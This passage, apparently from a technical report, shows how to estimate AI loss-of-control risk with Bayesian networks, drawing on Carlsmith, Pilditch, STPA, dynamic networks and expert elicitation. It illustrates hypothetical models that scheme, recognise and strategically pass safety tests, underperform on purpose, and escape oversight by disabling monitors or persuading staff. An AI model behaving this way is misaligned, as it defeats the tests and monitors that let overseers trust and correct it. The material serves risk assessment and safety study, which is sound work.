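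The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Multiplying the conditional probabilities in a chain like this gives the exact probability that all the premises are true, however they depend on one another, as long as each figure takes the earlier premises into account. Pilditch objects that such a chain implies a single path from cause to effect, whereas real causes branch and join, and that estimates built this way can be wildly overconfident. Mathematically, this objection goes too far, because Pilditch's own network can be written as a chain. The probability of misaligned goals is 0.442. Given misaligned goals, a workable design must exist, so the probability of circumventing control rises from 0.442 to 0.694. Given both misaligned goals and circumvention of control, the probability of sufficient power rises from 0.13 to 0.2. The product,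 0.442 × 0.694 × 0.2, is 0.061, the same as before.

The numbers in a chain are hard for people to judge. Few people asked for the second number would arrive at 0.694 without working through the common causes, and anyone who stayed near 0.442 would be too low. Carlsmith warns that readers may fail to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. With the network, people make simpler judgements, such as how likely misalignment is if there is a design and people are blind to the system, and the computer does the updating.

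Carlsmith's 5% and Pilditch's 1.68% come from models with different claims and different numbers, so the gap between them does not measure an error in Carlsmith's structure. One of the differences makes Pilditch's result suspiciously low. Carlsmith's first premise, that such systems are affordable and that someone knows how to build them, has a probability of 65%. Pilditch split this premise into two root nodes, gave each 65%, and drew no arrow between them, which lowers the combined probability to 42%. If the two nodes are always either both true or both false, the calculation should include the factor of 0.65 only once, and the result rises from 1.6% to 2.4%.

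### Splitting a claim into parts

Pilditch argues that analysts should unpack claims in this way, because a single probability may conceal assumptions about unstated parents. The amended version gives a small example. Suppose a build is feasible with probability 30%, and that a feasible AGI gets built with probability 80%. The probability of an AGI is then 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. Now add a second parent, incentive, with probability 60%, and let a feasible AGI get built 90% of the time with an incentive and 5% of the time without:

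0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.168, or about 17%

The new numbers imply that a feasible AGI gets built 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 56% of the time, whereas the analyst had said 80%. Unpacking the claim is useful because it exposes this contradiction, but it doesn't show which judgement is wrong. Pilditch calls the first answer a systematic overestimate, but if the 80% came from good evidence, the analyst should revise the new figures instead.

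Splitting a claim into steps can also make the result too low, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability and every extra step lowers the product. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where Carlsmith first shared the argument, one reader suspected that this explained why their estimate and Carlsmith's differed so much. Carlsmith answers that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it requires. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%, but admits that this is a weak check from someone already used to thinking in six steps.

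*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that listing the steps to a catastrophe biases estimates downwards, and that it would be better to ask what must happen to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. For example, someone who listed five steps to disaster and gave each an apparently cautious 50% would put the risk at 3%. Someone who listed five steps to safety and gave each 90% would put the risk at 41%, because all five would go right only 59% of the time. Neither list is wrong in itself, but the first assumes that a disaster needs many failures and the second that a single failure is enough. A network has to represent whichever of these its builder believes.

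### AND gates, OR gates and their noisy versions

Engineers express this difference with gates. An AND gate is a table in which a node is true only if all its parents are true. An OR gate makes it true if at least one parent is. Touzet and colleagues describe how analysts use both gates in fault trees. The analysts start from an unwanted event and work back to its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that would produce it.

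Pilditch's sufficient-power node is an AND gate, with design and susceptibility as its parents. The outcome node is nearly an AND gate too. Misaligned goals, circumvention, sufficient power and existence are each necessary, so together they form the only minimal cut set, and preventing any one of them reduces the probability of catastrophe to zero. The network has no OR gate at the top, so it includes no second route to catastrophe. Carlsmith says the six-premise chain gives a lower bound because a catastrophe could also happen by another route, without all the premises being true. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive to do so.

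Real causes seldom work with certainty, and noisy gates allow for that. In a noisy OR gate, each cause that is present has its own probability of producing the effect, and the effect fails to appear only if every one of them fails:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − q1) × (1 − q2) × ... × (1 − qk)

Suppose an agent could escape oversight by disabling a monitor (which works with probability 10%), persuading an employee (5%) or using a forgotten permission (20%). If it tries all three, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 32%. A further factor, called a leak, can represent unlisted causes. A noisy AND gate is the counterpart for necessary conditions, and it allows the effect to fail to appear even when they all hold. Pilditch's existence node behaves like this when there is an incentive. If every condition holds, the probability of a build is 95%, which leaves room for unforeseen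 obstacles.

Noisy gates are attractive because full tables grow exponentially with the number of parents. A node with k yes-or-no parents needs 2^k rows, so Pilditch's outcome node, which has five parents, has 32. If each parent had three states, it would have 243 rows. A noisy OR gate with five yes-or-no parents needs only six numbers, one for each parent and one for the leak.

Necessary conditions also keep the work manageable, because they fill most rows with zeros. The six dependent nodes in Pilditch's network have 68 rows in total, of which 43 are logically zero. The other 25 need a judgement, and 16 of those belong to the incentive node, which has four parents and no necessary conditions. Pilditch calls the strengths in that node's table speculative.

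The incentive table also contains a case that a noisy gate would get wrong. For an AGI with enough power for a catastrophe and easily observed properties, the probability of an incentive is 70% if it is aligned and controllable, 60% if it is only misaligned, and 30% if it is only uncontrollable. A noisy gate treats the two flaws as separate deterrents. Misalignment multiplies the probability by 60/70 and uncontrollability by 30/70, so an AGI with both flaws would still have about a 26% probability of an incentive. Pilditch put it at 1%, reasoning that almost nobody would want a machine that pursues the wrong goals and cannot be stopped. Together, the flaws deter people much more than their separate effects would imply, and only a full table can express that. In this network, using a noisy gate would raise the 2070 result from 1.6% to 2.0%, which is a tolerable error given the spread of the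 inputs, but an analyst can't know that without filling in the table.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Some safety engineers doubt that diagrams of this sort can capture loss of control. Their alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson developed for industries such as aviation, along with an analysis method called STPA. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains that in STAMP, a controller gives instructions to a process and uses feedback from it to keep it within safe limits. An accident happens when this loop stops working, which can occur even if every component does what its designers intended.

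STPA has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Next they draw the loops of control and feedback. They then go through each instruction and ask what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it needlessly, gave it at the wrong time, or kept it up for too long or too short a time. Finally, they look for what could cause each of these errors.

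When Carlucci and colleagues applied the method to a company that uses an AI coding agent, one problem they found was a shutdown command that comes too late. The person responsible makes the right decision and no single part is at fault, but an approval procedure has taken too long or the warning was waiting in a queue. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their monitoring as offline, meaning that reviews happen after an agent's session has ended, so a warning about a piece of code may arrive after reviewers have already accepted the code.

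They also found a loop in which the agent writes code, reviewers accept it, and the agent reads the accepted code as background for its next task. Tests, documentation and the reviewers' sense of what is normal gradually come to reflect the agent's judgement. If the agent has a consistent bias, it gets into the standards people use to look for it. An arrow diagram for one period can't include this loop, because the arrows would lead from the agent's code to the review standard and back to the agent's code, and a Bayesian network can't contain cycles.

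Feedback loops may matter even more across society. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an "accumulative" path to catastrophe, in which many local disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock makes them fail one after another. Feedback can also reduce the danger. Carlsmith expects serious failures to provoke product recalls, new laws or even bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. Pilditch cites such "warning shots" several times to justify a choice of probability, but the network has no arrow from an early incident to people's later caution.

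Part of the objection applies to fault trees but not to Bayesian networks. A node can stand for any uncertain event, such as "the warning arrives after the code is accepted", and not only for a broken part. A network can also represent several controls weakening at once through a common cause. But the point about loops holds for any network that covers a single period. Wisakanto and colleagues add a problem that affects every diagram drawn in advance. An AI system may discover ways to fail that its assessors never thought of, so the probability of failure changes as the system learns.

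STPA also has limits. Barrett and colleagues say that no hazard analysis method, including theirs, can guarantee to find every path to loss of control, and they leave open whether it works for AI far more capable than people. STPA also produces no probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards by likelihood, because the necessary records of incidents, alarms and reviews are not public and any estimate would look better founded than it was. But an assessor who must compare a risk with a stated tolerance needs an estimate. The two approaches work best in sequence, with STPA first to find the loops, delays and shared pressures, then a network to work out what follows if they have certain probabilities.

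### Repeating the network over time

A dynamic Bayesian network can represent a feedback loop by repeating the nodes for each period, with arrows running from one period into the next. For example, this month's code affects next month's review standard, which affects next month's code. No arrow points back in time, so the arrows don't form a circle.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose reviewers miss a biased piece of code in 10% of months if they missed nothing the month before, and in 70% of months if they did, because the earlier piece has become part of what they regard as normal. In the first month the probability of a miss is 10%. In the second it is

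0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16

In the third month the rate is about 20%, and it levels off at 25%. An analyst who put the first month's rate into a one-period network would underestimate the long-run rate by more than half.

Unlike a network of this kind, Pilditch's program calculates each year separately from that year's inputs, so nothing that happens in 2050 affects 2051. Its figures for a world with AGI also don't distinguish an AGI built in 2035 from one built in 2069, although by 2070 the world would have been exposed to the first for 35 years and to the second for only one. Pilditch acknowledges the problem and suggests a dynamic version as future work.

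Such a version would need more numbers. If each of the eleven nodes also depended on its own state the year before, every table would double, raising the total from 73 probabilities to 146, and the starting year would need another 73. That is manageable, but the new entries describe how fast things change, such as how quickly a review standard decays, and hardly anyone outside the companies has data on that.

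The length of a period is also hard to choose. The published material that Carlucci and colleagues used describes a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, during which an agent can take many actions. A network with monthly periods would miss any loop that finishes within the delay, and one with periods of a few minutes would need thousands of copies to cover a month. Analysts usually also save work by using the same tables in every period. Those tables stop being accurate when a company replaces its model, because the agent's behaviour changes suddenly while the monitors are still tuned to the old model.

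### A network without measurements

Pilditch's network does not use any test results as inputs. The priors, and the table entries that logic does not settle, come from earlier reports or from Pilditch's own judgement. Pilditch colour-coded the entries by source, marking those that experts had not yet studied as placeholders. The findings METR published in 2026 about agents' skills, their cheating and the quality of their monitors would therefore not change the 1.68% figure.

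Adding a node for a test score would not change this, because Pilditch's nodes describe a hypothetical AGI decades from now, and a monitoring test at one company in 2026 is only weak evidence about whether such an AGI could circumvent control. Measurements are more informative in a network about a particular model in a particular deployment, where tests can provide more direct evidence about the hidden states, such as whether the model would try to disable its monitor and whether the monitor would detect the attempt.

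## Updating the probability as test results arrive

A small network about one AI model is enough to show how test results change the probability of loss of control. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short and are not estimates for any real system. The event L is the target suggested earlier, which is at least bounded loss of control through the model's own actions within twelve months.

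| Node | Claim | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| C | The model is capable of every step that loss of control requires | 0.3 |
| M | The model is disposed to attempt it | 0.10 if C, 0.02 if not |
| O | Oversight would fail to stop an attempt | 0.4 if C, 0.1 if not |
| A | The model recognises tests | 0.6 if C, 0.1 if not |
| L | Loss of control happens | 0.5 if C, M and O are all true, otherwise 0 |

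Capability (C) is a common cause of the three nodes below it, because a more capable model is better at evading monitors and at spotting tests. The arrow from C to M is easier to dispute, since AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating. Loss of control (L) is a noisy AND gate. Its probability is 0.5 when all its conditions hold, because the model may still never get a good opportunity.

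Each of three tests is a child of the state it measures.

| Test result | Probability of this result |
|---|---|
| Capability test positive | 0.9 if C, 0.2 if not |
| Propensity test clean | 0.9 if M and A, 0.3 if M and not A, 0.95 if not M |
| Monitoring weakness found | 0.8 if O, 0.3 if not |

The propensity test has two parents, the model's disposition and A. It detects a disposed model 70% of the time if the model mistakes the test for real work, but only 10% of the time if the model recognises the test. A harmless model fails by accident 5% of the time. A means any dependence of behaviour on features that distinguish tests from real use. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar definition, which covers both strategic good behaviour and overfitting to test conditions, because the tests can't distinguish between them. The network has no arrow from A to the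 capability test, so it ignores models that underperform on purpose.

### Three test results

Before any testing, the probability of loss of control is

P(L) = 0.3 × 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.006, or 0.60%

Suppose the capability test comes out positive. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, so the odds of C rise from 3:7 to 13.5:7 and its probability from 30% to 65.9%. For a capable model, the rest of the calculation is the same as before:

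0.659 × 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.0132, or 1.32%

Next, the propensity test comes out clean. To find out how probable this was for a disposed model, we average over whether it recognised the test:

Capable and disposed: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66
Not capable but disposed: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36
Not disposed: 0.95

A clean result was likely in any case. Its overall probability is the sum over the four combinations of C and M, each weighted by its current probability:

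0.0659 × 0.66 + 0.5927 × 0.95 + 0.0068 × 0.36 + 0.3346 × 0.95 = 0.927

The first term, for a model that is both capable and disposed, makes up 0.0659 × 0.66 ÷ 0.927 = 0.0469 of the total. Multiplying this share by 0.4 and 0.5 gives a probability of loss of control of 0.94%. An assessor who ignored evaluation awareness would use 0.3 for every disposed model and get 0.44% from the same result.

Finally, a red team finds a weakness in the monitoring. The probability of this was 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5 with a capable model and 0.35 with an incapable one, or 0.4482 overall. Loss of control requires C, M and O together, so

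0.0469 × 0.4 × 0.8 ÷ 0.4482 × 0.5 = 0.0167, or 1.67%

| After | Capable | Disposed | Oversight would fail | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 30% | 4.4% | 19% | 0.60% |
| Capability test positive | 65.9% | 7.3% | 29.8% | 1.32% |
| Propensity test clean | 65.4% | 5.0% | 29.6% | 0.94% |
| Monitoring weakness found | 73.0% | 5.4% | 52.9% | 1.67% |

The order of the results does not affect the last row. If the red team had reported before the propensity test, the probability would have risen to 2.35% and then fallen to 1.67%.

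Each result also changes the probabilities of nodes it doesn't measure. Finding the weakness in the monitoring raises the probability that the model is capable from 65.4% to 73.0%, because in this network oversight fails more often against capable models. This increase is questionable if the red team was human, like the METR researcher at Anthropic, since a weakness found by a person is no evidence of the model's skill. An analyst who objects can split O into two nodes, one for the quality of the monitors, with no arrow from C, and one for whether they would fail against this particular model.

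The network also shows which further measurement would be most useful. After the clean propensity test, a second clean test of the same kind would lower the probability from 0.94% to 0.79%. Finding out whether the model recognises tests would change it much more, to 0.30% if it doesn't and to 1.75% if it does. The 1.75% is higher than the 1.32% before the propensity test because recognising tests is itself a sign of capability.

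### Multiplying separate estimates

Multiplying the separate prior probabilities of C, M and O gives too low a result, for the same reason as in Pilditch's network:

0.3 × 0.044 × 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.00125, or 0.125%

The network gives 0.60%, which is 4.8 times as high, because it uses the 10% and 40% that apply to a capable model instead of the averages of 4.4% and 19%. The error in Pilditch's network was half this size because its common cause had a higher prior probability. The error persists after testing. Multiplying the percentages in the last row of the table gives 1.05%, but the correct answer is 1.67%.

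Conditional factors, as in Carlsmith's chain, avoid this error. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, calculate expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation, times the expected severity. This assumes that automation does not change how often the system fails. They acknowledge that the assumption may be wrong, for example because companies test highly automated systems more rigorously.

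### Ten tests that share one weakness

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that produces ten research papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming (covertly pursuing goals of its own). Scheming looks very unlikely if the ten papers are treated as independent evidence. But if they all rely on the same theory of how such agents behave, an error in that theory can make all ten wrong.

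The illustrative network can put numbers on a case like this. After the positive capability test, let the model pass ten propensity tests instead of one. If it recognises one of them, assume it recognises them all, so the ten results share the parent A. For a capable and disposed model, the probability of ten clean results is then

0.6 × 0.9^10 + 0.4 × 0.3^10 = 0.209

An assessor who treats the ten tests as independent raises the average pass rate to the tenth power and gets 0.66^10 = 0.016. With or without that assumption, a harmless model passes all ten with probability 0.95^10 = 0.599.

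| Clean tests | Loss of control if all share A | If treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94% | 0.94% |
| 5 | 0.63% | 0.23% |
| 10 | 0.48% | 0.037% |
| 20 | 0.28% | 0.001% |

After ten clean tests, double counting makes the risk look 13 times smaller than it is. The first few clean results almost rule out a disposed model that mistakes the tests for real work. The remaining disposed models recognise tests and pass them almost as often as harmless models do (0.9 against 0.95), so further tests of the same kind provide little evidence. Lowering the estimate to 0.037%, the figure that double counting gives after ten tests, would take about 58 clean results in total.

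Real tests probably lie between the two columns, because a model may recognise some and not others. In practice, it matters how many distinct tests a developer has run. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The argument rested partly on eleven tests of situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own circumstances. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, and the reviewers counted about three distinct tests in total.

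They found a second common cause. A model that understands its situation well might still fail such tasks because it lacks persistence or skill with software tools. One missing skill could therefore produce failures across the whole set, so a network would need a node for that skill.

The reviewers used the idea of a likelihood ratio to weigh each piece of evidence, but they reported only categories such as "weak confirmation" because the probabilities would be highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. A Bayesian network deals with overlap and can represent doubt about what a test measures, as A does here, but it doesn't make the probabilities less subjective.

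Analysts can add a node only for a shared weakness they have thought of. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* traces shared weaknesses to agents that may have the same training, reviewers with the same biases, and common research methods. Checking papers in pairs may miss this dependence, because three or more papers can be dependent as a group even if every pair is independent. The dependence can also change suddenly. For example, if a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that relies on this being impossible becomes unreliable at once.

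### When clean results lower confidence

In the table above, more clean tests always reduce the probability of loss of control, however slowly, but this depends on the 0.9 entry. Suppose that entry becomes 1, so that a disposed model that recognises a test never fails it, while harmless models still fail 5% of the time by accident. The probability of loss of control then falls from 1.32% to 0.95% after two clean tests, but rises to 1.33% after ten and 7.1% after fifty. A long perfect record is suspicious because a harmless model would probably have failed at least once by then. METR's concern about future models that misbehave much less than current ones follows the same logic.

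Engineers have found this effect when assessing safety software. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider software that should fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, a target from the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. If test results are independent, software that fails exactly that often has only a 1% chance of passing about 46,000 tests in a row. But if the results are perfectly correlated, so that the software passes every test or fails every test, its chance of passing them all is 99.99%, however many tests are run.

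Salako and Zhao let the assessor remain uncertain about which case applies. In their example, the assessor is 5% confident that the results are positively correlated, and they calculate the lowest confidence in the software that is consistent with this doubt. As tests pass without a failure, this lowest confidence is at first almost the same as under independence, then rises more slowly, peaks, and eventually falls towards zero. Any software with some chance of failing would sooner or later fail an independent test, so an extremely long clean record is better explained by tests that are too easy or by a checking procedure that misses failures.

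This is a worst case recalculated for each length of test, not the path of a single assessor's beliefs. It also depends on assigning zero probability to the software being free of faults. Salako and Zhao mention preliminary results in which allowing for that possibility brings the two calculations much closer together. Allowing for negative correlation, where a failure tends to be followed by successes, makes no noticeable difference when no test fails.

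A follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), extends the method to records that contain failures, with examples from nuclear plants and self-driving cars. In some scenarios, a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with a few, because isolated failures among many successes are evidence that the tests can detect a fault and that their results are not perfectly correlated. Usually, though, each additional failure means the assessor needs much more testing to support the same claim.

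Adding a different kind of evidence helps only as far as the kinds really differ. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a six-node Bayesian network to model software backed by two arguments, a series of tests without failures and a formal check of the program against its specification. A wrong specification undermines the formal check and also makes the testers more likely to judge results by the wrong standard, so both arguments can be wrong for the same reason. In one plausible example, the second argument reduces the doubt about the software to a third. With other beliefs entered in the network's probability tables, an entirely favourable second argument leaves the expert less confident than the tests alone did. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens with real experts and real systems.

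In the illustrative network, the equivalent of a second argument would be evidence that does not pass through A, such as a model's behaviour in ordinary, unstaged use. Ten such results could still share another weakness, for instance a monitor that always misses the same kind of misconduct.

### Calculating with larger networks

The illustrative network, including its three test results, has eight yes-or-no nodes and therefore 256 combinations of states. The most direct way to update the probability of L is to list the 32 combinations that agree with the observed results and multiply the table entries for each. Adding up the products in which L is true and dividing by the sum of all 32 gives an updated probability of 1.67%. This method becomes impractical as networks grow, since 40 nodes have about a trillion combinations.

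Exact methods save work by summing over one node at a time, as early as possible. This is called variable elimination, and averaging over A to get 0.66 and 0.36 was one step of it, after which A can be dropped. The amount of work depends on the largest table created. Eliminating A first creates a table with four entries, one for each combination of C and M, whereas eliminating C first creates one with 16, because C has a direct link to each of the four other hidden nodes. Software therefore looks for an order that keeps the tables small. A related method, the junction tree, groups nodes to calculate every node's posterior in two passes. Both methods work well even for big networks if each node has few connections, but no known method is fast for every densely connected network.

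Littlewood and Wright instead solved their network with algebra, leaving 12 entries as unknowns and deriving a formula for the expert's confidence. This is feasible only for small networks, but the formula shows directly which beliefs make an additional argument raise or lower that confidence, whereas a program would give only one answer for each set of numbers.

When exact methods take too long, a program can estimate the probability by sampling. It draws a state for C from its prior, then states for M, O and A from the matching rows of their tables, and so on down to the test results. It repeats this many times, keeps only the runs whose test results match the real ones, and counts how many of those include a loss of control. In 100,000 runs of the illustrative network, about 17,000 would match all three results and about 285 of those would include a loss of control, so the estimate would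 be 1.67%, give or take a tenth of a percentage point.

As test results accumulate, fewer runs match them all, so throwing away mismatched runs wastes more computation. Likelihood weighting fixes the test results and weights each run by the probability of those results given the states drawn in that run. A run in which C, M, O and A are all true gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, and one in which all four are false gets 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.057. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods start from one combination of states that fits the evidence and repeatedly redraw one node at a time, given the current states of the others.

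Rare events are still hard to estimate by sampling. If loss of control had a probability of one in a million, 100 million ordinary runs would contain only about a hundred cases. A program can sample dangerous combinations more often than the probability tables imply and reduce their weights to compensate, but the estimate will still omit any route to loss of control that is absent from the network.

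This kind of sampling keeps the numbers in the tables fixed and only approximates the answer they imply, whereas the draws in Pilditch's program varied those numbers.

### When yesterday's posterior can be today's prior

Touzet and colleagues call Bayesian methods the natural framework for AI risk because assessors can keep updating an estimate as they evaluate models and observe new behaviour. In the simplest case, the posterior after one test becomes the prior for the next. This works only if the assessor carries forward the whole distribution, including how the nodes depend on one another. The 1.67% alone is not enough because it doesn't show how much of the risk comes from each hidden state. Separate probabilities for C, M and O are not enough either, as the 1.05% above shows.

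The assessor must also keep the updated probability of A after each propensity test. Resetting A to its original table each time treats the clean results as independent and gives 0.037% after ten tests, even though every step looks correct.

The hidden states must also stay the same between tests, but a company may change the model, its tools or its monitors. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that evidence about one version of a model gives no guarantee about the next, even if the change is small, unless the developer controls changes and repeats its tests. They also note that the safety argument relies on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are actively trying to improve. Google assumes in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular round of testing will not reach the corresponding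 dangerous level. In a network, this amounts to setting the probability of such a jump to zero.

A more careful assessor puts a transition step between the old posterior and the new prior. Suppose the company in the illustrative example releases a new version after the three tests. Assume that a capable model's successor is always capable, and that an incapable model's successor becomes capable with probability 0.3. Retraining may have changed the model's disposition, so the assessor returns M to its original table. Nobody has repaired the monitoring, so the finding about oversight still applies if the old model was already capable, and its probability of failing is then 0.64. For a newly capable model, the assessor returns to the table's 0.4. Before any test of the new version, the probability of loss of control is

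0.730 × 0.10 × 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.270 × 0.3 × 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%

The probability has risen from 1.67% without any new unfavourable results, because the clean propensity test no longer counts as evidence while the weakness in the monitoring still does. Different assumptions about the transition would give a different result, but carrying over 1.67% would also require an assumption, that the update changed nothing.

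Reusing an old system's probabilities for its replacement gives optimistic predictions once the replacement has passed some tests, even if it is surely better than the old system. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove this in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. Suppose an old program was equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 100 uses, and the new one is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 1,000. After 1,000 uses of the new program without a failure, an assessor who started from the old program's probabilities would be practically certain that the new one is perfect, since a program that fails once in 100 uses would almost surely have failed by then. But a program that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of a clean record, so the probability of a fault is actually about 27%. An AI model that misbehaves less often than its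 predecessor may likewise need more testing before a clean record is equally strong evidence that it has no fault, because a rarer fault is harder to detect.

An assessor is usually not sure that the new system is better. Littlewood and colleagues consider an old system that fails on a known fraction of demands, say 1 in 1,000, and an assessor who is 90% confident that its replacement is no worse. If the assessor knows nothing else, the worst-case expected failure rate of the replacement is about 10%, because there is a 10% chance that it is worse, and it might then fail on every demand. This figure is extremely pessimistic, but it shows that a system's good record is weak evidence about its successor without evidence on how the two are related.

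### "Belief at Risk", a filter for changing states

A state filter repeats the transition and the update at regular intervals. It is the simplest dynamic Bayesian network, with one hidden state and one observation in each period. *Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026) proposes such a filter for AI agents that act on uncertain beliefs. Its case study is about financial markets, where the hidden state is one of four conditions ranging from "risk-on", when investors are confident, to "crisis".

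Each day the filter first multiplies yesterday's probabilities by a transition matrix, a table of how likely each condition is to persist or give way to another. This produces a predicted prior. A large language model then reads the day's evidence and returns a probability for each condition. The filter combines the two:

new probability of a state ∝ (language model's probability)^η × predicted probability

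The symbol ∝ means that the filter rescales the results to add up to 1. The exponent η sets how much weight the filter gives the language model's answer, from none at 0 to full weight at 1. Dixon recommends values below 1 because language models can be overconfident, biased or sensitive to the wording of a prompt.

Suppose there are only two states, the predicted probability of a crisis is 10%, and the language model outputs 60%. With η at 1, the odds of a crisis are 1.5 × 1/9, so the filter gives about 14%. With η at 0.5, it gives 12%.

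In Dixon's data from 2021 to 2025, the neutral condition was the most probable on 84% of days. The probability of a crisis averaged 6.8% and peaked at 53.7%, rising markedly during the tariff shock of spring 2025 and the fighting between Israel and Iran that June. Dixon finds these movements plausible, but checks the filter against labels that come from rules of thumb about market behaviour, and does not treat them as the truth. For loss of control, even labels like these would be hard to obtain.

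The filter also double-counts the language model's prior. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence given each state, but the language model supplies the probability of each state given the evidence, which already includes that prior. If the model has a low prior for a crisis and outputs 10% on a day with no news, the filter counts this as new evidence against a crisis, and does so again the next day. If the model then outputs 60%, the jump from its usual 10% is strong evidence of a crisis, yet the filter responds only weakly, as in the example above. Dividing each output by the model's usual probability for that state would remove much of the problem, whereas a smaller η only reduces its effect.

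Dixon also defines a risk score, Belief-at-Risk, which multiplies the filter's uncertainty by a factor for how much its beliefs have just changed and by the size of recent bad losses. The score is zero whenever the filter is certain, even if it is certain of a crisis. Dixon warns that an agent can be confident, wrong and dangerous, but the formula would give such an agent a low score. For loss of control, the posterior probability of the dangerous state is more useful than this score.

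*CENTRY* also passes each posterior through a transition model before using it as the next prior. It tracks separate risk states for an AI system's data, hardware and models, whereas Dixon tracks a single condition of the environment. It assumes these states change slowly and models them separately from the fast-changing interaction between the system and its surroundings, so one odd session need not count as a lasting change in the model. A network for loss of control could also treat M as slow to change, with a larger transition probability whenever the company retrains the model.

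An assessor also often does not know the conditions under which evidence from ordinary use arose. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for machine-learning components in safety-relevant systems, keeps a separate estimate of performance for each situation and divides each observation among the situations according to their probabilities. This approach would also suit a record of good behaviour that may come from sessions the model took for tests. If the probability that it did is 40%, then 40% of the record counts towards the estimate of the model's behaviour in tests and 60% towards the estimate for real use.

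A filter uses only the evidence available so far, which is all that anyone has when making a decision. Smoothing also uses later evidence, so it is only possible in retrospect. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) applies a two-state filter to the successive steps of a language model's reasoning and uses smoothing only for analysis afterwards. The distinction matters when assessors judge past decisions. If a monitoring failure in June makes it likely that a model was already disposed to misbehave in March, smoothing raises the estimate for March, but the company may still have been right to act on the lower estimate it had then.

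## Turning benchmark scores into probabilities with expert panels

The illustrative network uses invented probabilities. To base a real decision on such a network, an assessor would need to estimate them, and where there are no data the estimates usually come from a panel of experts. The most developed example for AI comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. In December 2025 it published nine Bayesian networks that estimate how much damage cyberattackers do each year with and without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the networks and their results.

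These networks model misuse, in which a person attacks and the AI only helps. But they have the same central problem as a network for loss of control, which is that no data connect a test score with an amount of harm.

### From a scenario to an annual loss

The method has six steps. SaferAI first chose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. The lists in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations, which four cybersecurity experts helped reduce to nine. These range from an amateur with a budget of at most $1,000 altering a company's invoices to a leading state's best hacking unit stealing missile designs.

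The second step splits each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. Their product is the expected damage per year. SaferAI split the probability of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers try to achieve at each stage of an attack. The network includes a stage only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. Where a stage involves several techniques, the network combines them with an AND gate, an OR gate or, if the attacker can try only one of them, a "choice" gate. The gates have no leak for unlisted methods, so the networks treat those methods as impossible.

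Third comes a baseline, the risk without any useful AI. In the scenario that SaferAI studied most closely, criminal groups of about ten people break into small companies through a flaw in a public website, steal their data and encrypt their files for ransom. From police reports, industry surveys and past cases, Murray and colleagues estimated the baseline as

10 groups × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million per year

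They could check this roughly against the real world, since it implies that each gang member brings in about $210,000 a year in ransoms before costs, which is believable. The inputs are still rough, because the published averages for a ransom payment included both $0.55 million and $3.9 million.

An outside expert reviewed each baseline. To test one reviewer, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, and the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. He was evidently reading critically, but three planted errors are a small test, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that seeing a finished model may shift a reviewer's estimates towards it.

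The remaining steps are to choose measurements that indicate how much AI helps, ask experts what those measurements imply for each factor, and combine their answers.

### The benchmark score as a root node

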